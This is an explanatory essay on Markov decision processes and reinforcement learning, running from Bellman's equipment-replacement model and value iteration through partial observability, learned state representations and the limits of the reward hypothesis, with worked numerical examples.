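# Reinforcement learning as the study of Markov decision processes: what the framework's generality gives and what it costs empirical research

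## What is a Markov decision process, and what does solving one mean?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, each of which brings a reward and changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well in such a setting by trial and error, using only the rewards and without being shown the correct action. Operations researchers in the 1950s used MDPs to plan repairs and catalogue mailings. Computer scientists now use them to describe many problems, including chess and robot control, and often define reinforcement learning as the study of how to solve MDPs.

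### The parts of the model

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) gives the average immediate reward for taking that action in that state. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This constrains how the states are defined more than it constrains the world, because each state must include everything about the past that still affects the future.

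A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return adds them up:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A delay of ten steps cuts a reward to about a third of its size at γ = 0.9 and to about a thousandth at γ = 0.5. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, say γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

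Discounting rewards is one of several ways to define what the agent should maximise. If the task has a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, the agent can maximise the plain sum of rewards over those steps. It can also maximise the long-run average reward per step. Kaelbling and colleagues draw a small MDP in which the only real decision is which of three paths to take at the start. Over five steps, the first path is best, with a return of 6 against 0 for the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second is best, with a return of 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. The third has the highest long-run average. Which policy is optimal therefore depends on the criterion. The discounted return is the usual one, largely because the mathematics is easier.

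The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. V∗ and Q∗ are the highest values that any way of behaving can achieve. Solving an MDP means finding a single policy that achieves V∗ from every state.

It isn't obvious that such a policy exists. The best rule from one starting point might be a poor one from another, or good behaviour might require a long memory. Szepesvári (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for MDPs*, sets out the standard theory, and for finite MDPs with discounting the answer is reassuring: some fixed rule from states to actions does as well as any behaviour, however elaborate. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

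V∗(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) }

The sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′ and weights the value of each by its probability. The expression in braces is Q∗(s, a), the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted average value of the next state. maxₐ takes the largest value of this expression over all actions. There is one such equation for each state, with the unknown values on both sides, and when γ is below 1 the system has exactly one solution. Anyone who has Q∗ can act optimally without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q∗ in each state.

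### A machine that wears out

Suppose a machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn with probability 0.2. Running a worn machine earns 4, and it stays worn. The owner's only decision is whether to run a worn machine or repair it. A repair costs 5, earns nothing that step and makes the machine good again.

Take γ = 0.9 and suppose the owner always repairs. Then

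V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(good) + 0.2 V(worn))

V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(good)

and the solution is about 77.1 for good and 64.4 for worn. To check that this is optimal, try running the worn machine once before going back to the plan. That gives 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0, which is less than 64.4. Repair is right.

If the owner of the same machine gives later rewards less weight, with γ = 0.5, it is better to keep running the machine when it is worn than to repair it. Running the worn machine forever is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8, and a good machine is then worth 18. Repair is worth −5 + 0.5 × 18 = 4. Repair becomes the better choice when γ is above about 0.68.

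With two states one can solve the equations by hand. The general method is value iteration: start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, take what comes out as the new guess, and repeat. Starting from zero, at γ = 0.9:

| Round | Good | Worn: run | Worn: repair | Better choice when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 | run |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 | run |
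| 3 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 11.1 | repair |
| 4 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 16.8 | repair |
| 5 | 34.3 | 19.2 | 21.5 | repair |
| Limit | 77.1 | 62.0 | 64.4 | repair |

The figures in round n are the best discounted returns with n steps left. An owner who will scrap the machine after two more steps shouldn't repair it, but with three steps left, repairing it is slightly better. The policy is right from the third round on, although in that round the values are still less than a third of their final size. As Szepesvári explains, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so fifty rounds at γ = 0.9 bring both values within 0.4 of the true ones. At γ = 0.99, the error is only guaranteed to shrink by at least one per cent a round.

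### Planning and learning

The example so far assumed that the wear probability and the payoffs were known. Planning means working out a good policy from a complete description like this. In learning, the agent starts without the description and discovers as much of it as it needs by acting. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, point to a common case in between, where a simulator is available. A simulator takes a state and an action and produces a random next state and a reward, without anyone having to write out the probabilities. Engineers often find a simulator easier to build than a table of probabilities, and an agent can crash a simulated aircraft without destroying a real one.

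A learner can estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them, estimate the Q-function directly, or adjust the policy itself and keep the changes that raise the return. All three approaches require exploration. A learner that never tries repairing its worn machine will keep collecting a reward of 4 per step and never discover that a repair would raise its return.

Planning requires computation, measured in arithmetic operations and memory. Learning requires computation too, but also experience, and an algorithm's sample complexity is the amount of interaction it needs before it finds a good policy. A problem can require a lot of computation and little experience, or the reverse. A chess program is given the exact rules, so it doesn't need to learn the model, but it still faces an enormous computation. The owner of an unfamiliar machine has to learn the wear probability from experience,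 but the calculation is trivial once that probability is known.

How much experience the owner needs depends on how close the chance of wear is to the threshold where the better choice changes. At γ = 0.9, with the payoffs above, repair is better whenever that chance is below 5/9, or about 0.56. The true chance is 0.2, so a few dozen runs would be enough to identify the better choice, and the owner needn't estimate the chance accurately. If it were 0.55, the owner would need tens of thousands of runs to be reasonably sure it was below 5/9, though the two choices would then be worth almost the same. A worst-case bound is a guarantee or limit for the hardest instance in a class, however rare that instance is. A bound for the class of all such machines would therefore reflect those with a chance of wear near 5/9 and reveal little about how many runs this machine requires.

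Many learning algorithms have been proven to converge eventually to optimal behaviour, a guarantee that Kaelbling and colleagues call "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". An agent that quickly reaches 99 per cent of the optimum may be preferable to one that approaches the optimum slowly. As a measure of learning, Kaelbling and colleagues favour regret, the reward an agent loses by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the first step, but they note that results about regret are hard to obtain.

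### When the table is too big

An explicit description of an MDP lists every state and transition in a table. The machine's table has a handful of entries, but a factory with fifty such machines, each either good or worn, has 2⁵⁰ states (about 10¹⁵), too many to write out. A compact description instead gives rules that generate the table. For the factory, it consists of the rule for one machine and the number of machines.

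If the fifty machines don't affect one another, the owner can solve the problem for one machine and apply the solution to all of them. This independence is an example of structure, meaning any regularity that lets an algorithm do better than the worst-case bound. If the machines share a single repairer, the owner has to decide which to mend first, so solving the problem for one machine is no longer enough, even though the full problem takes hardly any longer to describe.

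Real problems are more like the factory than the machine. The arcade game Pac-Man has simple rules, but Szita and Lőrincz (2006), in *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, estimate that it has about 10⁷⁰ states. Each of the 178 dots in the maze is either there or eaten, which gives more than 10⁵³ combinations before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the four ghosts. Value iteration cannot finish even one round on this game, because each round updates every state.

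The usual response is function approximation. Instead of a table with one entry per state, the learner uses a function with adjustable parameters that takes a description of the state and returns an estimated value or an action. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network. Changing a parameter changes the outputs for many states at once, so experience in one state carries over to others that the function treats as similar. Whether this helps depends on whether those states call for similar actions, which the definition of an MDP does not guarantee.

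### From equipment replacement to reinforcement learning

The worn machine is close to the problem that gave the model its name. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, a RAND Corporation paper, Bellman (1957) considered a machine that produces items, some of them defective, and sometimes breaks down. The machine has several possible sources of failure, and the chance of failure depends on age, so the state records how many items the machine has produced since each source was last examined. At each stage the operator may carry on, inspect or replace parts. Bellman wrote the best achievable total over N steps in terms of the best total over N − 1, which is value iteration, and proved that under certain conditions this total grows in proportion to N, at the same rate from every starting state. He called the general technique of solving a long decision problem by way of shorter ones dynamic programming.

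Ronald Howard came to the same model while working for Sears, Roebuck on which customers should receive mail-order catalogues, as he describes in a recollection first published in 1978 (Howard, 2002). The model had about 50 states, with a transition each season, and the reward was the profit from a customer's purchases less the cost of the catalogues. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer produced a policy that gave up some immediate profit to move customers into better states later, much as the repair does. The predicted gain was a few per cent, or several million dollars a year, and a trial on a closely monitored set of customers confirmed it. The runs were slow, and Howard suspected there was a more direct method. After six months' work he arrived at policy iteration, which computes the value of the current policy exactly, switches each state to the action that looks best given those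 values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

Howard was unhappy that the model had come to be studied mainly by mathematicians. In 1978 he knew of only one other significant application. He thought that people with suitable problems didn't know about the models, and that those who did seldom came across such problems.

Research on learning by trial and error developed largely apart from this. Christopher Watkins, who helped to join the two, tells the story in *Turing Award 2025*, a web page congratulating Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on that prize. In 1987 Sutton gave him a 1983 paper, written with Barto and Charles Anderson, on a program that learned to balance a pole. The algorithm worked, but it seemed to Watkins unconnected to any theory. He found a theory in his company's library, in a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the whole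 MDP was known. Watkins asked what an animal or agent could learn by moving through an MDP one state at a time, without knowing its structure.

His simplest answer was Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate of Q∗ for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the new state. This is the Bellman equation with one observed transition in place of the average over all of them. Ian Witten had proposed a learning rule for MDPs in the 1970s, but Watkins's 1989 thesis, and two papers with Barto and Sutton the same year, gave the field a common language. In 2004 Barto and Dietterich reported that reinforcement learning researchers had "widely adopted" MDPs for sequential problems. They added that researchers do not fully agree on what sets the field apart, and doubted whether a definitive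 answer would be useful. Kaelbling and colleagues define reinforcement learning without mentioning MDPs, as the problem of an agent that must learn how to behave by trial and error in a dynamic environment.

### The argument from generality

If one model covers catalogues, pole-balancing and Pac-Man, what should a researcher expect from a general method for solving it? One line of argument runs as follows:

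1. MDPs cover very many of the problems that seem to need intelligence.
2. Because they cover so much, no algorithm can be efficient on every MDP.
3. Progress therefore depends on studying, by experiment, the structured problems that the world contains.

Littman, Dean and Kaelbling already made many of these points in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995). They reviewed the proven results on the running time of MDP algorithms and found them "of marginal use to practitioners". The standard methods made little use of the structure of particular MDPs, and earlier experiments had found many easy problems mixed in with extraordinarily hard ones. They suggested studying the existing algorithms thoroughly by experiment, starting with a suite of benchmark MDPs, and turning to narrower classes of MDPs with structure that an algorithm could exploit.

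Szita and Lőrincz made the complaint more bluntly eleven years later, writing that the MDP model is "too general in some respects". They credit the point to Lane and Smart's *Why (PO)MDPs Lose for Spatial Tasks and What to Do About It* (2005). (A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly.) Researchers expect a reinforcement learning algorithm to handle any MDP in the same way, and the time this takes must grow at least as fast as the number of states, which can number in the billions in practical problems. But many of those problems have short descriptions that a more specialised algorithm might use.

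The claim about efficiency is false on one natural reading. Littman and colleagues point out that linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves any MDP in time polynomial in the size of its explicit table, which computer scientists usually count as efficient. Efficiency is a much stronger requirement when the description is compact. An efficient algorithm for the factory would have to run in time polynomial in the number of machines, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of states. A limit on computation also implies nothing about sample complexity, so the argument needs separate support for each.

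The inference from intractability to the need for experiment is weaker still. Someone can accept that general MDPs are intractable and conclude that the field needs better theorems about special cases. Littman and colleagues also asked for a clear mathematical account of which MDPs allow good approximate solutions with little computation. Experiment is indispensable only if something about the structure of real problems can't be worked out in advance by theory.

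Pac-Man is a small example of the experimental route. Szita and Lőrincz wrote 40 plausible rules of play by hand and used a search procedure, biased towards short policies, to select and rank them. The resulting policies averaged 7,636 points on the first level, out of a possible 13,900. A policy written entirely by hand averaged 5,670, rules picked at random from the same 40 scored 257, and five people who were not experts averaged 8,064. The search therefore contributed a great deal, but the rules it searched were built from observations, such as the distance to the nearest ghost, that the researchers had chosen because they already knew what mattered in the game.

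## How are very different problems turned into Markov decision processes?

Writing a problem as an MDP means deciding what goes into the state, which actions the agent has, how the state changes and what earns a reward. The table shows one way to do this for each of four problems.

| Problem | State | Action | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against a fixed opponent | The position, including castling rights | A legal move | The move, then the opponent's reply | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, otherwise 0 |
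| Inventory control | Units of each item in stock | Units to order | Stock plus deliveries, less random demand | Sales less the costs of ordering and storage |
| Drug dosing | The patient's latest measurements and the drug still in the body | The next dose | The body clears some of the drug and the illness responds | Points for healthy measurements, less a penalty for side effects |
| Theorem proving | The statements still to prove and the facts available | A proof step | A proof checker applies the step | 1 for a finished proof, otherwise 0 |

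The chess entry has no second player because the player can treat the opponent's replies as part of the transition, provided the opponent always answers a given position with the same probabilities. The same game is therefore a different MDP for each opponent. In an example from *Lecture MDP1*, a set of slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the opponent's reply to a move left leads to a score of 7 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 5. The reply to a move right leads to −8 with probability 0.6 or 50 with probability 0.4, an average of 15.2, so moving right is better. Against an opponent who always picks the worst reply for the player, moving left gives 3 and moving right gives −8, so moving left is better.

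*A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) describes an inventory problem with ten items, each with an average demand of 8 units a step. One item costs $5 a unit plus $20 an order, sells for $12 and costs 50 cents a unit to store for each step. If a shop has 3 units, orders 10 and sells 8, it takes in $96, spends $70 on the order and pays $2.50 to store the remaining 5. The reward is $23.50 and the next state is 5. This assumes that the order arrives at once, which the description doesn't specify. If delivery takes two steps, the state must also include the orders on their way. The description also includes a penalty for lost sales but gives no figure, so whoever writes the MDP has to choose both the delivery time and the penalty.

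If each item's stock can be anything from 0 to 50, the ten items together have about 10¹⁷ states. But the items as described are independent, like the fifty machines in the previous section, so the shop can solve ten separate problems with 51 states each.

In drug dosing, a well-chosen state can replace a long record of past doses. Suppose half of the drug in the body leaves each day. A patient who took 100 mg yesterday and one who took 200 mg two days ago both have 50 mg left. If only the amount in the body matters, the state can be that amount alone. If patients build up a tolerance, the state needs another entry to track it.

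For theorem proving, researchers use a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A tactic is a command that changes what remains to be proved. Induction, for instance, replaces a statement about all whole numbers with two smaller statements. In the common formulation, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), tactics are the actions. The transitions are deterministic, but the reward usually comes only with a completed proof, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. Provers therefore often combine a learned policy with a search that tries several tactics and backtracks when one fails, an option a doctor doesn't have after giving a bad dose.

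Even a logic puzzle such as 3-SAT fits the form, with actions that set one variable at a time to true or false.

### Taking the whole history as the state

Often the latest observation isn't enough to predict what comes next. For example, it takes two successive photographs of a moving ball to show its direction. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, gives classical physics as an example of a process that becomes Markov once the state includes the last two observations.

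Letting the state be everything the agent has seen and done so far formally makes every process an MDP, as Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*. Because the current state contains the whole history, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the best policy over histories is the best that any agent could follow. Text generation uses this construction when the state is the prompt plus every token written so far, as in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025).

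When each history is treated as a state, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, each step can extend a history in four ways, so after 20 steps there are 4²⁰ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion. The same history also never occurs twice in one run, so Q-learning can't return to a state and improve its earlier estimate.

The argument from generality starts from the claim that MDPs cover very many problems. The history construction makes this claim less informative than it sounds, because any problem with actions, observations and a reward to maximise fits if the state can be as large as one likes. *MDP notes*, from the University of Washington, explain that an agent can aim to maximise expected reward without the Markov property. The property helps the agent find a good policy efficiently, but only if the state is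 small enough to be useful.

One compromise is to keep only the last few observations. *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) gives an example of what an agent can lose by keeping too little. Two states look identical but require different actions. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action gets a reward of 1 at most once, then −1 at every later step. One that chooses at random averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action and reward can work out which state it is in, so it makes at most one mistake and gets 1 at every other step.

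### Beliefs about a hidden state

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has the same parts as an MDP, plus a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent sees the observation but not the state. Hasinoff explains that the standard way to turn a POMDP into an MDP is for the agent to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and treat that belief as its state.

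Take the machine from the previous section, which is either good or worn, and suppose that the owner can't see which. A sensor gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. The owner starts at even odds and the sensor reads "worn". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine is worn is now

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

A second reading of "worn" raises it to

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

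If the second reading had been "good", the belief that the machine is worn would have returned to 0.5. This assumes that the machine stood idle between readings. If it ran once, the owner must first allow for the 20 per cent chance of wear, which raises the belief from 0.85 to 0.88. The second "worn" reading then raises it to about 0.98.

The belief is now the state. At a belief of 0.85, running the machine earns 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 4.9 on average, and each possible reading leads to a new belief. The belief can replace the full history because two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for what happens after any action.

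The construction also lets us calculate how much information is worth. If the owner has no sensor and can't see the earnings either, the belief that the machine is worn rises with each run after a repair, from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and so on. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to repair after seven runs, when the belief has reached 0.79. A newly repaired machine is then worth 66.3, compared with 77.1 if the owner can see its condition, so no sensor is worth more than the difference of 10.8.

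Two hidden states become infinitely many beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1. With a thousand hidden states, a belief is a list of a thousand probabilities. An exact solution is still possible in principle for a finite horizon, but Hasinoff reports that the computation required can grow doubly exponentially with the horizon, and that in 2003 the best exact algorithms could handle no more than a few dozen states.

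Approximations can take much less computation. One that Hasinoff describes averages the Q-values of the fully visible MDP, weighted by the belief. For the machine without a sensor, this gives a repair after nine runs instead of seven and loses less than one per cent of the value. It does badly when the agent has to give up reward to get information, because it acts as if the state will become visible at the next step anyway.

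### Uncertainty about the environment itself

Updating a belief requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner doesn't know. The learner can treat these probabilities as hidden, like the state. A Bayes-adaptive MDP is an MDP whose state includes the agent's current beliefs about how the environment works.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through the simplest case, a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then a machine that has paid out w times in n pulls has probability (w + 1)/(n + 2) of paying out on the next pull. The state is the list of w and n for each machine, and solving the MDP gives the best strategy for the remaining pulls.

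Hutter (2009) notes that clinical trials have the same form. Suppose an old drug cures 55 per cent of patients and nobody knows anything about a new one. For a single patient, the old drug is the better choice, with a probability of 0.55 against 0.5. With two patients to treat in turn, it is better to try the new drug on the first. If it works, its estimated cure rate rises to 2/3 and the second patient gets it too. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the second patient gets the old drug. The expected number of cures is

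0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

compared with 1.10 for using the old drug twice. The agent needs no separate rule telling it to explore, because the return already includes the value of what it learns.

This preserves the best trade-off between exploring and exploiting, judged by the agent's initial beliefs. The strategy that makes this trade-off may still do worse than another in any particular environment.

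With two arms, each pull has two possible actions and two possible outcomes, so 20 pulls allow 1.1 trillion histories. But the order of the results doesn't matter, so the agent only needs to count how often each arm gave each outcome, and there are only 1,771 possible lists of these counts. With ten arms there are about 69 billion. For a fixed number of arms, the number of lists grows only as a power of the horizon, so Kaelbling and colleagues are too pessimistic when they describe the computation as exponential in the horizon. In a general MDP, though, the agent needs a count for every combination of state, action and next state, and Hutter (2009) calls the optimal trade-off between exploration and exploitation computationally intractable in all but extremely simple cases.

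The slot machines are one of those cases, even when there are many. Kaelbling and colleagues describe Gittins's result that, when rewards are discounted, one can compute an index for each arm from its own counts alone, and always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. Ten arms then require ten small calculations. This works because pulling one arm leaves the others unchanged, and the ten-item shop has the same kind of structure.

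### Posing a problem and solving it

In 2020 the machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman divided automating a task with reinforcement learning into two parts, posing the task as an MDP or POMDP and finding its optimal policy. Buckman thought most problems were easy to pose because the framework is so general, but that the obvious way of posing them usually gives an MDP too hard to solve. For instance, if the reward arrives only at the end of a long episode, the agent may never find it.

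People therefore change the MDP by adding intermediate rewards or training the agent in a simulator. But the changed MDP may have a different optimal policy, so a perfect solution to it can perform badly on the real task.

Buckman's main example is the 2015 program by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. The program clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, used a discount factor of 0.99 even though the games end on their own, and treated the loss of one life as the end of the game. These changes worked as a way of posing Atari games as MDPs because they seem to alter the optimal policy very little on most of the games. Clipping rewards would be a bad method for solving arbitrary MDPs, since it is easy to invent one where clipping ruins the policy.

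Mixing the two parts can lead researchers to misjudge an algorithm. Buckman imagines a simplified version of the game Pong whose optimal policy scores 15 on that version and 18 on the real game. Another policy scores only 14 on the simplified version but happens to score 19 on the real one. An algorithm that finds the first policy is better at solving the simplified game, but it looks worse than one that finds the second if researchers report only scores on real Pong. Buckman recommends also reporting results on the simplified version, and treating those as more important in research on solving MDPs.

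Buckman remarks in a footnote that nobody needs an algorithm that solves every MDP, only one that solves the MDPs corresponding to problems people care about, and that this set is almost certainly much smaller because the world is regular. This is the move from the second step of the argument from generality to the third. It is plausible, but a smaller set isn't necessarily an easier one. The set also depends on how people formulate their problems, so some of the structure that makes a problem solvable comes from the person posing it. The ten-item shop, for example, can be written as one MDP with 10¹⁷ states or as ten with 51 each.

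### Letting a program choose the state

Hutter's 2009 paper is an attempt to hand part of that job to a program. Hutter called the extraction of a good state from raw observations an art that takes designers a lot of effort, and looked for a formal criterion to replace it. The program considers many maps from histories to states. A map might keep the last two observations, or the colour and shape of an object that a robot is tracking. It then scores each map by how compactly one could record the agent's experience with it:

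cost = bits for the states + bits for the rewards given the states + bits for the map itself

The best map takes the fewest total bits to record the states, the transition probabilities between them, and the rewards. Too few states make the rewards hard to predict, so they take many bits to record, while too many states increase the bits needed for the states and transition probabilities.

Hutter gives a tiny example. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. Someone who knew this would keep the last two observations. Hutter's formulas, which leave out small constants and here the cost of the map, give these totals in bits:

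| Observations kept | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 210 |
| 1 | 53 | 223 |
| 2 | 48 | 156 |
| 3 | 73 | 246 |

After 20 steps there is too little data to justify a memory, and keeping no observations scores best by a small margin. By 100 steps the right answer scores far better than the others. Keeping one observation rules out half of the possible rewards, but it scores worse than keeping none in both columns because recording the state takes as many bits as it saves.

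This turns the choice of state into a search problem, but the search may be hard. Hutter ended a short version of the paper, *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), with a list of open problems, including how to propose good maps and whether this cost is the right thing to minimise. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) applied the idea to four test domains, first searching for a good map and then running Q-learning on the states it produced.

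Hutter's 2014 paper drops the requirement that the new states behave like an MDP. It is enough to group together histories for which every action has nearly the same optimal Q-value. One can then build a small MDP from the groups whose optimal policy is nearly optimal for the original problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of states needed to get within ε of the best possible return is at most

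(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))ᴬ

where A is the number of actions. Nothing about the environment appears in this bound. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible return), nine million states are enough for any environment whatever. With ten actions the bound is about 6 × 10³⁴.

But making the groups requires the optimal Q-values, as Hutter says, and anyone who had those would already know how to act. The theorem still shows that when there are few actions, every problem has an MDP of manageable size whose solution nearly solves it, so a hard problem is one where that MDP is hard to find. Hutter hoped that a learner could search a rich class of maps and settle on one that fits.

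More recent attempts start from a description in plain language. In *A-LAMP*, Je-Gal and colleagues divided the work among several copies of a language model, which identified the goal, decisions and constraints, wrote out the MDP, and then wrote the code to train a policy. On the ten-item inventory problem, the system produced a correct MDP in all 20 trials, working code in 55 per cent and a good policy in 30 per cent. The same model working alone produced a correct MDP in 65 per cent of trials, working code in 5 per cent and a good policy in 5 per cent. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

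The paper's examples show that such a measure can miss errors. In a trial that counted as successful, the written constraints for balancing a pole on a cart rule out negative velocity, so the cart could never move left. In another, the stated goal for a car climbing a hill is to minimise the total reward. Each step gives a reward of −1, so that would mean taking as long as possible. In the pole example, the system specified a standard environment that others had already written, which could explain why the mistake did no harm.

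*ClawEnvKit* (2026) automates a similar job for AI agents that use software tools. Language models turn a plain description into a task, tools and a scoring rule, then check the result and regenerate it up to three times if a check fails.

### What a common form gives research

Once a problem is posed as an MDP, any algorithm for MDPs can run on it. Je-Gal and colleagues used one learning algorithm for pole balancing, wireless scheduling, drone deliveries and inventory. A larger example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* describes it as using a value network in the style of AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof learned from its own successful sequences of proof states and tactics, and in 2024 it solved three problems from the International Mathematical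 Olympiad, including the hardest. Although the method carried over from board games, the mathematical problems still had to be written in a formal language. AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal problems, and the same lectures describe translating mathematics into Lean by hand as extremely time-consuming.

Hutter (2014) proves that if a map from histories to states yields a true MDP, the optimal policy of that MDP is optimal for the original process. Theorems about learning in small MDPs then also apply to a robot with a camera, if someone has found such a map for it.

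The framework also makes software easier to reuse. In the widely used Gym interface, an environment is a program with two main functions. *Reset* starts an episode and returns the first observation. *Step* takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended. Researchers can test a new algorithm on dozens of environments without changing the algorithm, and anyone who builds a new environment can try existing algorithms on it the same day.

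However, the interface gives an algorithm very little information about a problem. In the ten-item shop, *step* returns ten stock levels and one profit figure, with no indication that the items are independent. Unless the algorithm learns this from experience, it has to treat the shop as one problem with 10¹⁷ states instead of ten problems with 51 states each.

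## What does writing a problem this way assume or leave out?

Anyone who writes a problem as an MDP assumes that the goal is a sum of rewards, that the state holds everything about the past that still matters, and that there is a best policy to find. Critics have disputed all of these assumptions, and some would rebuild the field without them.

### Can a reward express any goal?

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives at each step. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

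Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis in a fixed environment. A designer has a task in mind and looks for a reward, depending only on states and actions, that would make a learner carry it out. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks of each kind have no such reward.

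Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states, a pattern called exclusive-or. Suppose an agent packs two gloves, and the state records only whether it is packing the first or the second. Either order is fine as long as the gloves make a pair. Let the rewards be a for packing a left glove first, b for a right glove first, c for a left glove second and d for a right glove second.

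| First glove | Second glove | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | a + γd | Yes |
| Right | Left | b + γc | Yes |
| Left | Left | a + γc | No |
| Right | Right | b + γd | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones, and if they tie for best, all four tie. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help.

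These tasks are inexpressible only for a given choice of state, so changing the state can help. If the state also records which glove went in first, a reward of 1 for completing a pair is enough. Another example from the paper is a robot on a grid that may start in any direction but must then keep to it. Adding the first direction to the state solves that too, but roughly quadruples the number of states.

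Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. People don't choose goals at random, though, so it is hard to say how often this matters. Two of their other results are more useful to a designer. A linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. And a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in.

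### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
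- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** The first step of a history changes the value of the rest only by a fixed multiple.

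The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility u for every history. That already gives a reward of sorts, since a designer can pay the agent the change in utility at each step. But computing this payment may require a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes that need by requiring

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

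The discount γ can differ from step to step but stays between 0 and 1. The first step can therefore add to the total reward or shrink the weight of later rewards, but it can't reverse which of two continuations is better. Wanting a matching pair of gloves breaks this rule, because after a left glove the agent should prefer a right one, and after a right glove a left one.

A larger state can repair a failure of the fifth condition, but failures of the others are more serious. Suppose a courier firm wants the highest profit it can get with at most ten late parcels a day on average. Plan A earns 5 with ten late parcels and plan B earns 8 with sixteen, so the firm must choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the firm opens at all. Plan A then averages 2.5 with five late parcels and plan B averages 4 with eight, so the firm should prefer B. This reversal violates independence,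 so no single reward captures the firm's goal. Bowling and colleagues show this with a similar example.

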